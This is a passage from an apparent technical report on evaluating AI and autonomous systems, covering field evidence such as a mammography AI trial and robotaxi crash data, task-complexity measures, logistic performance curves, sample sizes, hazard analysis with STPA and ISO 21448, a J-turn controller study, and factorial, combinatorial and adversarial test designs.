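The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These matter because a screening programme can raise its detection rate by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have hurt anyone. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12 percent fewer. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The result met the trial's criterion for being no worse than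 standard screening, but did not show that screening with AI was better.

This is much stronger evidence than the other cases provide. Random assignment meant the two groups had similar women, clinics and equipment, so the procedure is the only likely explanation for a large difference. The trial also tested the whole procedure, including the radiologists, and followed the women to find out which of them developed cancer.

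But the operation was fairly simple compared with driving on a freeway or fighting on a battlefield. Staff took standard images under controlled conditions, on one make of mammography machine, and a radiologist still read every image. The trial shows that AI can work well in a busy screening programme, but not that the same software would do as well with different machines, less experienced radiologists or no radiologist.

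### Limits of field evidence

What the public learns about a system depends on who has a reason to report it. A few days before Claude described the flawed plans in DASH-2, the Air Force stated in a press release that the exercise had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical", as The War Zone notes. Selective reporting can also make a system look worse. A video of the Waymo trying to pass the highway patrol spread widely online, but people rarely share videos of robotaxis slowing down as they should. Collections of published failures or successes therefore can't show how often systems fail.

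In most field cases, several conditions also change at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a drop in performance. Between Afghanistan and the Philippines, the background changed from dust to jungle, but the light, the weather and people's clothing presumably changed too. The 40-point drop is a good reason to retest a model before using it in a new country, but developers can learn little from it about which images to add.

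Data on exposure, meaning how often a system faced the condition in question, are often missing. US companies must report crashes involving their driverless cars, but not the miles those cars drive. For 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo vehicles, including those with a supervisor on board, 50 involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles. Only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate whether the other companies' cars were safer or more dangerous. Even for Waymo, Teoh and colleagues had to judge hundreds of crash reports by hand, which they call unsustainable as the fleets grow.

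## How can we measure how well an algorithm scales with complexity?

The users' requirements usually determine how to measure success on a performance curve, but complexity has no standard unit. The experiments described above counted distractors, robots, steps or required words, and nobody knows how many robots add as much complexity as ten distractors. Testers therefore have to choose a measure of complexity for the horizontal axis before they can measure how well an algorithm scales.

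### Intrinsic and extrinsic complexity

Doctor and colleagues divide complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists whether or not an AI agent is present, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent. In one of their examples, a big rock in a robot's path is insignificant to a robotic bulldozer but matters to a robotic vacuum cleaner.

The intrinsic part has two "spaces". The environment space contains everything in the setting, including objects, other actors, the relations between them and the rules they follow. The task solution space contains only the ways to complete the task, so a busy street adds little complexity for a car that has to move one yard. The extrinsic part has four spaces: the agent's scoring, the goals it might pursue, the plans it could make, and its skills, which include its sensors, hardware and software.

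The framework is not entirely consistent about where the task belongs. The paper's abstract describes extrinsic complexity as dependent on both agent and task, but the framework puts the task solution space in the intrinsic part. A longer follow-up, *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023), ties extrinsic complexity to the agent alone. According to both papers, measuring only intrinsic or only extrinsic complexity gives a skewed result.

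An experiment with legged robots supports that warning. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared ways of training five four-legged robots in simulation. Eight numbers described each terrain, such as the height of its stairs and the width of its gaps. A difficulty setting, *d*, shrank every feature toward flat ground:

terrain at difficulty *d* = flat + *d* × (full terrain − flat)

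When *d* was 0.25, one standard training method succeeded on 84.5 percent of terrains with a robot called W01-TEK, but on only 14.9 to 34.9 percent with the other four robots. Differences in robot size or too little training are unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers scaled the terrain to each robot's size and gave the other four more than three times as much training. However, they chose the range of terrain to suit the W01-TEK. Because *d* was the same for every robot, it would have been a poor predictor of success on its own.

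### What simple measures leave out

The simplest measure of complexity is a count of objects, actors or steps. Testers can set it exactly, and users understand it. But a count gives a fish on the far side of a harbour the same weight as one in front of the camera, and it doesn't reflect how the objects are arranged or whether they affect one another.

The size of the state space is the number of distinct situations that can arise, usually given as a base-10 logarithm. In tic-tac-toe, each of nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, which gives an upper bound of 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, many of which the rules forbid. A related measure for games counts possible sequences of moves. With *b* choices per move and *d* moves in an average game, its value is log₁₀(*bᵈ*).

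Both numbers can be enormous for an easy task. Doctor and colleagues imagine an agent in a version of the video game Minecraft that has to chop down one tree in a forest of a million. The number of possible states is astronomical, but the agent only has to walk to the nearest tree.

Sparsity, the share of possible action sequences that succeed, takes the goal into account. In another of their examples, the agent starts 12 moves from a tree, has 43 possible actions at each step and must finish in 13 steps. Only 792 of the 43¹³ possible sequences work, or about five in every 10¹⁹. An agent acting at random would almost never succeed, but a program that can see the tree and walk toward it always would, so sparsity is a poor guide to difficulty for a competent agent.

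Entropy measures how evenly a set of things is spread across types. If type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the total, then:

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Entropy does not measure how much the types of object differ or how much each type matters. A street with equal numbers of four models of grey saloon car has an entropy of 2 bits. A street where 90 percent of the moving objects are cars and 10 percent are children has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, although most drivers would find it harder. Entropy also depends on how many categories the tester chooses.

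Entropy can also be hard to interpret. Doctor and colleagues treat diversity as highest when entropy is half its maximum, so they describe a set of photographs with entropy at 92.5 percent of the maximum as having low diversity. In their pole-balancing example, however, they take higher entropy as a sign of more diversity.

Description length is the amount of information needed to specify something. One Minecraft task, making a pogo stick, has about 10⁶⁰ possible states, but by one count about 630 pieces of information describe a typical state. Researchers can also measure the size of the smallest agent that reaches a given level of performance, such as the neural network with the fewest layers. This measure is closer to what a tester wants to know, but the result depends on which kinds of agent they try. A small network may also be able to do a task but be very hard to train for it.

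Statistical distance compares the test data with the training data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a federally funded US research centre, recommends "robustness curves" with such a distance on the horizontal axis. One of its suggested distances is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If condition *c* has share *P(c)* in the test data and *Q(c)* in the training data, then:

D = Σ *P(c)* ln[*P(c)* / *Q(c)*]

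Suppose 5 percent of a detector's training images show fog, compared with 50 percent on the coast where it will work. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95), or 0.83. It would also be 0.83 if the fog stayed the same and the share of trucks that are blue rose from 5 to 50 percent, even though that change would not affect a detector that relies on shape. If no training images show fog, even one foggy image in a thousand on the coast makes the divergence infinite.

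A set of empty scenes can also be as far from the training data as a set of crowded ones, so distance measures novelty more than complexity. Distance is most useful when testers can't predict which feature of the operation will change.

### The search for a single score

The pole-balancing task that Doctor and colleagues use is a good check on these measures. They compared the standard task with a version that has gravity about 25 times stronger, and with a three-dimensional version that adds moving balls.

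| Measure | Standard | Strong gravity | Three-dimensional |
|---|---|---|---|
| State space (log₁₀) | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Share of action sequences that succeed | 11.7% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Entropy of observations (bits) | 20.6 | 17.6 | 100.0 |

Strong gravity cut the average performance of learned controllers by about half, but the state space did not grow, sparsity hardly changed and entropy fell. A tester who relied on these three measures would have expected strong gravity to make little difference. The measures are still informative, since all three indicate that the three-dimensional version is more complex.

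More sophisticated scores have failed similar checks. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, examined two that rely on running thousands of untrained policies with random parameters. The first, policy information capacity, measures how much a policy's parameters determine its total reward:

PIC = H(*R*) − average of H(*R* | *θ*)

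Here *R* is the total reward and *θ* the parameters. A high value is supposed to mean an easy task, because changing the policy makes a clear difference to the reward. The second score uses the chance of behaving optimally instead of the total reward.

The researchers applied both scores to simulated one- and two-joint arms that had to reach a target. When the reward increased as the arm got closer, the first score ranked the two-joint arm as the easiest (4.20, compared with 4.15 and 4.01 for two one-joint arms), but that arm was the hardest in training. For the two-joint arm, the second score also ranked a reward given only at the target as easier to learn from than a gradual one, but a standard learning algorithm succeeded only with the gradual reward.

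Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that random policies rarely come close to good behaviour, so their results contain little information about how hard good behaviour is to learn. Both scores did rank the three arms correctly when the reward came only at the target. The order treated as correct rests on control theory and one main learning algorithm, and different tasks might be hard for another algorithm.

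Difficulty is also hard to measure because it depends on the form in which the agent receives its information. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) found that the same underlying problem can be far harder for an agent that sees pixels than for one that receives the positions of objects as numbers. Measures that ignore this difference predicted performance poorly on their own.

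Complexity scores can work within one domain. Doctor and colleagues cite a 2014 study of text by Remus and Ziegelmayer, which found a strong correlation between a standard classifier's performance and measures such as word rarity and entropy. Nobody has shown that one score predicts failure across text, robots and driving. Doctor and colleagues do not expect a "one size fits all" measure, because every score condenses many facts into one number. They also leave open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder or only harder on average.

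Rating tasks on several scales may work better than giving each task a single score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks for language models on a range of separate demands and uses these ratings to predict performance. However, a scale for reading or reasoning would not obviously help someone who tests a robot in fog.

Testers evaluating a single system can avoid most of this problem by choosing a factor that they can control and that matters in the operation, such as the number of objects on a table. They need a general measure only to compare different domains or predict performance without testing.

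### Fitting a performance curve

Once testers have chosen a factor, they can measure the curve in six steps:

1. Fix the requirement before testing, for example 80 percent success at picking up a named object. Otherwise it is tempting to choose a threshold that the system happens to meet.
2. Choose the factor and its levels. The levels should include the simplest case and extend at least as far as the operation does. Gilewicz and colleagues also tested their robots on flat ground, to check that skill on rough terrain had not come at the expense of basic walking.
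3. Hold the other factors constant, and randomise whatever can't be held constant. Their robots faced the same 2,048 random terrains at two difficulty settings, so a chance draw of nastier terrain could not explain a lower score at the harder setting. Running the levels in random order prevents a worn gripper from affecting only the last and hardest ones.
4. Run repeated trials at each level.
5. Fit a curve and calculate its confidence interval.
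6. Find the level at which the curve crosses the requirement.

For results that are either a success or a failure, the usual choice is the logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − bx)))

Here *x* is the level of the factor. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the model assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a − bx

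A hypothetical robot arm makes 100 attempts at each of six levels of clutter:

| Distractors | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 95 | 92 | 87 | 81 | 72 | 61 |

The best fit has *a* = 2.93 and *b* = 0.25. Three numbers summarise the curve.

The slope, *b*, measures how fast performance falls. Each extra distractor multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.25), or 0.78, but the drop in percentage points varies. The arm's success rate falls by 3 points with the first two distractors and by 11 with the last two.

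Retained performance is success at a chosen level divided by success at the baseline. With ten distractors, the arm retains 61/95, or 64 percent, of its baseline performance. This number can mislead testers who compare systems. An arm whose success falls from 70 to 63 percent retains 90 percent of its performance but never meets the requirement.

The crossing point is the level at which the curve reaches the required success rate, *q*:

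x* = (a − ln[q / (1 − q)]) / b

For *q* = 0.8, this is (2.93 − 1.39)/0.25, or about 6.2 distractors, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 5.3 to 7.1. The best estimate is that the arm can handle six. A cautious tester would certify it only for five, the largest number at which the curve's lower confidence limit is above 80 percent.

The crossing point should match the users' requirement. Gilewicz and colleagues report the largest obstacle a robot passes half the time, which is convenient for comparing training methods. On the arm's curve, the 50 percent point would be nearly 12 distractors, about twice as many as the arm can handle at 80 percent. MIT Lincoln Laboratory likewise recommends favoring models that tolerate larger changes before they fall below the required performance, even if they do slightly worse on the original data.

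Testing at several levels is more informative than testing only at the required one. *Binary Response and Single Stress Factor Test Methods* (Burke and Truett, 2017) illustrates this with armour, which testers shoot at different velocities to learn when bullets go through. In one common plan, testers fire 16 shots at a single velocity and accept the armour only if none penetrates. A pass gives about 80 percent confidence that the chance of penetration at that velocity is no more than 10 percent, but it doesn't show how much margin is left. If even one shot penetrates, the armour fails, and the testers still don't know what velocity it can withstand.

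The logistic curve can't represent a decline that levels off at 50 percent, or performance that dips and then recovers, so testers should always plot the raw results beside it. Fitting the curve also fails if every trial succeeds up to one level and every trial fails above it, which Burke and Truett call separation. Any sufficiently steep curve then fits the data equally well, and the remedy is to test more levels between the last success and the first failure.

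### Two factors at once

A curve for one factor can't show whether that factor interacts with another. If testers vary both clutter and fog for a vehicle detector, log-odds of detection are a convenient way to check for an interaction, because separate effects add up on that scale.

| Condition | Success | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95% | 19.0 | 2.944 |
| Clutter only | 90% | 9.0 | 2.197 |
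| Fog only | 88% | 7.3 | 1.992 |
| Both, expected without interaction | 78% | 3.5 | 1.245 |
| Both, observed | 52% | 1.1 | 0.080 |

Clutter lowers the log-odds by 2.944 − 2.197 = 0.747, and fog lowers them by 0.952. With no interaction, the log-odds with both would be:

2.944 − 0.747 − 0.952 = 1.245

The separate effects predict log-odds of 1.245, which is a success rate of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.245)), or about 78 percent. The detector actually succeeds 52 percent of the time, with log-odds of 0.080. The interaction is the difference, 0.080 − 1.245 = −1.165, so the odds of success are less than a third of what the separate effects predict. One possible cause is that fog blurs the sharp edges the detector normally uses to separate a vehicle from clutter.

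A tester who changed one factor at a time would measure 95, 90 and 88 percent, all of which pass. A tester who also calculated the combined effect would expect 78 percent and still approve the detector. But in scenes with both clutter and fog, the detector fails on nearly half of the vehicles. One more test, of that combination, would have exposed the problem. With ten factors, there are far too many combinations to test them all, and choosing which ones to test is a separate problem.

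Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. If the losses added up in percentage points, the expected result would be 95 − 5 − 7 = 83 percent. A score of 80 percent would then be worse than expected in percentage points but better than expected in log-odds. A result of 52 percent is far below both predictions, so the scale doesn't matter here.

### How many trials each level needs

For a success rate *p* measured over *n* independent trials, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately:

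1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

When an algorithm succeeds in about 80 percent of trials, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 25 trials, 8 with 100 and 4 with 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

Fitting a curve reduces the number of trials needed, because results at one level also provide information about the others. In the robot arm example, the 100 trials with six distractors would alone give a margin of error of nearly 8 points. The fitted curve has a margin of about 3.4 points there, which would take about 500 trials to match using that level alone. This precision depends on the logistic shape being right.

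Measuring an interaction takes more data than showing that a system misses a requirement. If the vehicle detector had 100 trials in each of the four conditions, the result with both clutter and fog would be 52 percent, give or take 10 points, which is clearly below the required 75. But the interval for the interaction would run from −2.49 to 0.16, which includes zero, so the testers couldn't rule out that the separate effects of clutter and fog explain the failure. With 200 trials per condition, the interval would run from −2.10 to −0.23. Nearly half the uncertainty comes from the easiest condition, because 100 trials there produce only about five failures. Testers who want to measure an interaction should therefore add trials where the system rarely fails as well as where it often does.

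These calculations assume independent trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's mean performance as its average over a distribution of environments, and estimates it from environments drawn independently from that distribution. Ten attempts in each of ten kitchens can provide less information than one attempt in each of 100 kitchens. If a robot always succeeds in some kitchens and always fails in others, repeat attempts in the same kitchen add nothing, and the margin of error for a success rate near 80 percent is about 25 percentage points instead of 8.

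Training involves chance, so a developer who wants to know whether an algorithm scales also has to train it several times. Gilewicz and colleagues trained every method five times on each robot. On the Go2 robot, one method averaged 28.0 percent success with a standard deviation of 12.7 points between training runs, and some runs on that robot never produced a policy that could walk. A buyer who will field one particular policy can test that policy alone.

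### Average and worst case

An algorithm with a good average can still perform poorly in some conditions, as the Waymo example showed, and two algorithms with the same average can have different weaknesses. Two of the training methods that Gilewicz and colleagues compared each succeeded on about 62 percent of random terrains with the Go1 robot. On types of structured terrain that neither method had used in training, such as regular stairs and trenches, one succeeded 46 percent of the time and the other 39 percent.

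Chance can make worst-case scores look too low. Gilewicz and colleagues scored each policy on the worst quarter of terrains. They point out that if a robot had exactly a 50 percent chance of succeeding on each of 2,000 terrains, with four attempts at each, the worst quarter would appear to have a success rate of only 19 percent, because those would be the terrains where the robot had bad luck. They avoided this error by using one set of attempts to pick out the worst terrains and another to score them.

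MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends plotting two curves of a model's performance against the size of small changes to its input. One uses random changes, such as sensor noise. For the other, a program searches for the change of each size that is most likely to make the model fail. The laboratory encourages this second test even when an opponent is unlikely, because it can reveal weaknesses that random changes miss. But the search may miss the worst change, and a better search might find it. The worst input may also never occur in the operation, so a poor score is a reason to investigate rather than proof that the system will fail.

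### Baselines

A falling curve doesn't show whether the algorithm is weak or the task has become harder for everyone. The Project Maven figures for tanks in snow have this problem because they don't include soldiers' accuracy in snow. Testers of the vehicle detector can avoid it by showing the same images to trained people. If the people do about as badly as the detector, a different sensor may help more than a better algorithm.

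The scale of the score can also change with complexity. *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) describes a learned agent for vibration tests, with more patterns of vibration at higher levels of complexity. The agent's average reward rose steadily with complexity, which would suggest that it did better on harder problems, but those problems may have offered more reward. Instead of comparing raw rewards, the researchers counted how often the agent beat an established method for placing sensors, which is a fairer comparison between levels.

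A conventional program is often cheaper to run than a study with people, and even random actions can be a useful baseline, as they were in the firefighting simulation. No baseline measures difficulty perfectly. People may fail in fog that radar can penetrate, and a conventional planner may fail only because it runs out of computing time. Using two different baselines helps because they are less likely to share a weakness. Baselines should also be tested on the same scenes and with the same time limit as the algorithm, or the comparison will mix the effects of different scenes and time limits with the effect of complexity.

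### Beyond the tested range

A fitted curve can predict success at untested levels of complexity. For the robot arm, it predicts about 12 percent success with 20 distractors, with a confidence interval from 5 to 26 percent. That interval accounts only for random variation in the trials. It assumes that the logistic shape holds beyond ten distractors, where there are no data. The arm's success might instead level off near 60 percent or drop to zero at 12 distractors, and the experiments described earlier include both a plateau and a sudden collapse.

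Estimates can be imprecise even close to the tested levels. In one of Burke and Truett's examples, most shots were fired near the velocity at which half of the bullets penetrate the armour. The 80 percent confidence interval for that velocity was 36 feet per second wide. The same shots gave an interval 150 feet per second wide for the velocity at which 10 percent penetrate, which matters more to the person behind the armour.

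If the arm will have to work among 20 distractors, developers need to test it with 20. If they can't, they should limit its stated operating conditions to 10 distractors.

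## Which test conditions reveal failure before fielding?

To measure a performance curve, testers first decide which factors to vary. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists more than twenty, including humidity, sun angle, wildlife and snow, and estimates that their combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Testers can shorten the list by starting from the harm they want to prevent. They then choose which combinations to run, and the best choice depends on whether they want to find failures or estimate the failure rate in use.

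### From hazards to factors

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how a system could cause harm, even if every part of it works as designed. As an example, take an invented patrol boat with no crew. It watches a harbour with a camera and radar, reports small boats that enter a closed area and follows them until the police arrive. An operator on shore can take control by radio. STPA has four steps:

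1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. One loss is a collision, and the hazard is coming within 20 metres of another vessel.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Here the operator commands the software, the software commands the engine and rudder, and the sensors and radio link carry information back.
3. List the unsafe control actions. The software might not give a command the boat needs, give a harmful one, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply one for too long or too short a time. For example, the boat might turn away from a kayak too late.
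4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action. The boat might turn too late because rain hides the kayak from the radar while low sun blinds the camera.

The factors to test are the causes from step 4, which here are rain, sun angle and the size of the other vessel. If the operator should have ordered the turn, delay on the radio link is also a factor.

The guidebook describes a team that applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The team began the analysis after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before flight testing. It found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some issues concerned the handover of control between the software and a person. The case doesn't show how many of the 50 would have caused an accident, and STPA gives no probabilities. Its results also depend heavily on the analysts'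 skill.

Car makers have a similar method in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard covers hazards caused by an inadequate specification or inadequate performance rather than by a fault. Its central idea is the triggering condition, which ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* defines as a condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction, possibly leading to a hazardous event. Low sun is a triggering condition for a car whose camera copes badly with glare. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), engineers look for such weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and repeatedly link both to the hazards and to the criteria for acceptable risk.

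The standard also divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). Testers can run the known hazardous scenarios directly, but they have to search for the unknown ones. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes one way to search, using software that turns conditions such as clutter and narrow passages into simulated layouts and flags a layout as a new hazard if it makes the navigation software break a safety limit.

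ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats or hardware faults that fall under a separate standard, so an analysis that followed only ISO 21448 could miss a jammed radio link or a broken radar. For these, the guidebook recommends failure path testing, in which testers deliberately cause network failures, slow responses, invalid inputs or memory shortages. They then check that the system recovers, or at least fails in a controlled way.

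### The J-turn study

*ManeuverGPT* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025) shows how much the choice of test conditions can change a result. The study used language-model agents to develop a J-turn controller in a driving simulator. In a J-turn, a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards, which can avoid some collisions that braking can't. The agents revised a schedule of steering, throttle and brake commands after each attempt. With a saloon car, 90.11 percent of attempts ended within 10 degrees of the intended 180, compared with 70.57 percent for a sports coupé.

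Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a controller of this kind under conditions that they say its development had not varied. They used the steps of STPA to get from possible failures to factors:

| Possible failure | Unsafe control action | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Car turns too little or too far | Moving to the next phase too early or too late | The two switching settings, initial state of the car |
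| Tyres lose their grip | Steering harder than friction allows | Weather and road friction |
| Car spins out of control | Letting the rotation grow too fast | Reverse speed, steering |
| Car rolls too far | Shifting too much load to one side | Reverse speed, road friction |

The switching settings are the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the angle it has turned through when it begins to counter-steer. The researchers also varied the time of day, which changed only the lighting, and how long the simulation continued after the manoeuvre. Neither should make a difference, so varying them was a check on the test itself. The six factors gave 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 combinations, and the researchers ran each one once.

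To complete the manoeuvre, the car had to turn through 180 degrees, give or take 10, while the controller was active. To pass, it also had to end under control, with almost no spinning or sliding in the last half-second. The car completed the manoeuvre in 215 trials (18.7 percent) and passed in 195 (16.9 percent).

| Factor | Levels | Trials passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, cloudy, fog, rain | 20.1%, 20.1%, 4.9%, 22.6% |
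| Wait before starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 seconds | None at 0.5 seconds, 17.0–27.1% at the others |
| Reverse speed when steering starts | 6, 10, 14, 18 metres per second | 14.6%, 48.3%, 4.2%, 0.7% |
| Angle when counter-steering starts | 75, 90, 105 degrees | Depends on reverse speed |
| Time of day | Day, night | 16.8%, 17.0% |
| Time simulated afterwards | 0, 5, 10 seconds | 16.7–17.2% |

In 666 trials the car turned too little, and in 299 of those it turned less than 30 degrees. In another 271 it turned too far. The two switching settings interacted strongly. At 6 metres per second, the car passed only if it began to counter-steer at 75 degrees, while at 10 metres per second it sometimes passed at all three angles. A tester who varied the angle at only one speed would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other speed.

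Rain cut road friction by a third but did not lower the pass rate. Fog seems to have been much worse, but the cars in the fog trials were already rolling at the start, so the effects of fog and that movement can't be separated. The failures at 0.5 seconds probably happened because the simulator had just placed the car on the road and its suspension was still settling. A real car wouldn't start this way, but it might enter a J-turn while still rocking from hard braking.

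The drop from 90 to 17 percent therefore exaggerates how badly the controller copes with new surroundings. The switching settings are part of the controller, so many trials in the grid tested altered versions of it. At the best combination of settings, 54 of 96 trials passed. No trial with the shortest wait passed, and only 14 fog trials passed in the entire grid. Excluding both groups leaves 54 trials at those settings, and at least 40 of them (74 percent) must have passed, which is much closer to the original 90 percent.

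The study's evidence about scoring is more convincing. The simulator's own success score accepted any final angle within 25 degrees of a half-turn and included movement after the controller had finished. The combination of 18 metres per second and 105 degrees scored best, with 54.2 percent success, but no trial with those settings passed the stricter test. The car had typically turned 158 degrees when the controller finished, and it coasted through the rest of the turn.

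### Starting at the extremes

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also examined whether testers could have learned the same things from fewer trials. They designed a search with four stages and replayed it on the results they already had:

1. Test the extremes, meaning every combination of the lowest and highest levels of the five factors that have a natural order, in all four kinds of weather. This took 2⁵ × 4 = 128 trials.
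2. Wherever a pass and a failure differ in only one factor, test the level halfway between them, and repeat until they are neighbours. If a wait of 0.5 seconds fails and 6.5 seconds passes, the next trial uses 2.5 seconds. If that passes, the failure boundary lies between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. This stage took 60 trials.
3. Test the middle levels, in case performance there differs from performance at the extremes (32 trials).
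4. Test every untried neighbour of each pass, until tested conditions surround all the passes (411 trials).

Whenever the later stages produced new disagreements, the search went back to halving. It stopped after 631 trials, saving 521 (45 percent). It found 181 of the 195 passes. The ones it missed were all at 14 and 18 metres per second, where the car passed only occasionally.

If the search misses a few passes, testers will think the controller more limited than it is, which is a fairly safe mistake. But this kind of search could equally miss a small pocket of failures surrounded by passes, which is a real danger with learned models. Coverage figures may not show the gap. Coverage was 100 percent in the sense that every level of every factor appeared in at least one trial, and 92.8 percent by a stricter measure, the share of the failure boundary that the search had tested.

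The testers could have cut the number of trials further by dropping the two factors that made no difference, lighting and the time simulated afterwards. The other four factors have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 192 combinations, fewer than a third of the trials the search used. The testers would have needed some extra trials to confirm that the two factors were irrelevant, but probably not hundreds.

Halving saves many more trials when a factor has many levels. With 65 levels and a single boundary, testers need eight trials (the two ends and six in between) instead of 65. But the method relies on each result being repeatable. If a system succeeds 90 percent of the time at some level but happens to fail in the one trial there, testers will look for the boundary in the wrong place. They can reduce this risk by running several trials at each point and comparing the success rate with the requirement.

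### Factorial designs

The J-turn grid is a full factorial design, so it includes every combination of the chosen levels. If outcomes are random, one trial per combination gives little information about any single combination. The design still measures average effects well because each level appears in many trials; each kind of weather, for example, appeared in 288. Testers can also estimate interactions because every level of one factor appears equally often with every level of the others.

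A fractional design runs only some of the combinations, at the risk of confusing one effect with another. Suppose the patrol boat's testers want to examine rain, low sun and heavy traffic, each either present or absent. Instead of all eight combinations, they run four:

| Rain | Low sun | Heavy traffic | Intruders reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 90% |
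| No | Yes | Yes | 50% |

The average is 90 percent in rain and 70 percent in dry weather, but rain may have no effect. The difference may arise because the boat performs badly when low sun and heavy traffic occur together, and the only test with both was in dry weather. Testing the other four combinations would settle the question. Fractional designs work best for identifying the most important of many factors, when strong interactions are unlikely or testers can follow up surprising results.

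The guidebook recommends sequential testing, in which each round of tests builds on the results of the last. Testers can begin with large batches of cheap simulated runs, discard conditions in which the system always succeeds or always fails, and use expensive, realistic tests for the remaining conditions. This approach depends on the simulation being accurate enough to identify which conditions to discard.

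### Every pair of levels

Ten factors with four levels each have about a million combinations. Combinatorial testing doesn't run them all, but covers every combination of levels within each small group of factors, such as each pair. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair of factors, so at least 16 tests are needed. Software that arranges the tests typically needs around 30.

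Covering every triple is more work. There are 120 × 64 = 7,680 triples of levels, which need at least 64 tests.

*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) cites studies suggesting that interactions among six or fewer inputs trigger most software failures. This is the usual argument for combinatorial testing, but the finding concerns software in general, and a learned model's errors may depend on more inputs at once. Covering all combinations of six factors with four values each would also take at least 4⁶ = 4,096 tests, so testers often stop at pairs or triples.

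One trial per pair is too few when outcomes are random. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that a machine-learning system can give different results for the same inputs. Even if a model always gives the same answer for the same image, its results can vary across the many possible scenes with "fog and clutter". The vehicle detector from the previous section succeeded only 52 percent of the time with both fog and clutter, so testers who ran a single trial of that pair would miss the problem slightly more often than not.

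The opposite mistake is also likely. Suppose another detector succeeds 95 percent of the time in all conditions. In a set of 30 tests, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent. Each failed test will contain 45 pairs of levels, and the testers may blame one of those pairs for a failure that happened by chance.

Repeated trials help with both problems. Suppose testers try each pair ten times, in different scenes, and flag any pair with three or more failures. They will flag the fog-and-clutter pair 93 percent of the time, and a pair on which the system succeeds 95 percent of the time about 1 percent of the time. With 720 pairs, that still produces about eight false alarms, so each flagged pair needs a second round of tests. Ten trials of every pair require at least 160 tests instead of 16.

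Arranging the tests carefully matters less when testers can run many of them. If testers choose every level at random, 30 tests miss about 104 of the 720 pairs, but 100 tests miss about one. A pairwise design is therefore most useful for tests like sea trials, where each run may take a day.

### Random variation and adversarial search

Domain randomisation uses random choice on a much larger scale. For each simulated run, software draws new values for the surroundings, such as light, weather and terrain, and for the system, such as sensor noise. Developers use it to train models, and the guidebook recommends it for testing too. It can produce combinations that nobody would have thought of. But it can't vary a factor that the testers left out or go outside the ranges they set, and it may waste runs on impossible scenes, such as snow on a hot day.

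Random variation is also a slow way to find rare failures. If a system fails in one of every thousand scenes the software can generate, 1,000 runs have a 37 percent chance of missing the problem, and 3,000 runs have a 5 percent chance.

Adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next test. It is called adversarial search when the aim is to make the system fail. For the patrol boat, a program might start with an intruder passing near a ferry and record how long the boat takes to report it. The program then makes small changes to the intruder's speed and route, keeps those that lengthen the delay, and repeats until the boat misses the intruder. This works best with a graded score such as delay, because a result of only "reported" or "missed" doesn't show whether a change has brought the boat closer to failure.

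Chandra Shekar and colleagues cite driving research that cut the testing needed by orders of magnitude by training other simulated cars to create dangerous situations. However, this kind of search can find the same weakness a hundred times while missing others. To prevent this, testers can start from many different scenes and penalise failures that resemble ones they already have. They also need to limit what the program may change, or it may produce unrealistic failures, such as the boat missing an intruder travelling at 200 knots.

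Human opponents may invent tricks beyond those a program's designers allow it to use. The guidebook therefore recommends dedicated teams who try to make a fielded system fail. It also warns that assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats.

### Searching for failures or sampling expected use

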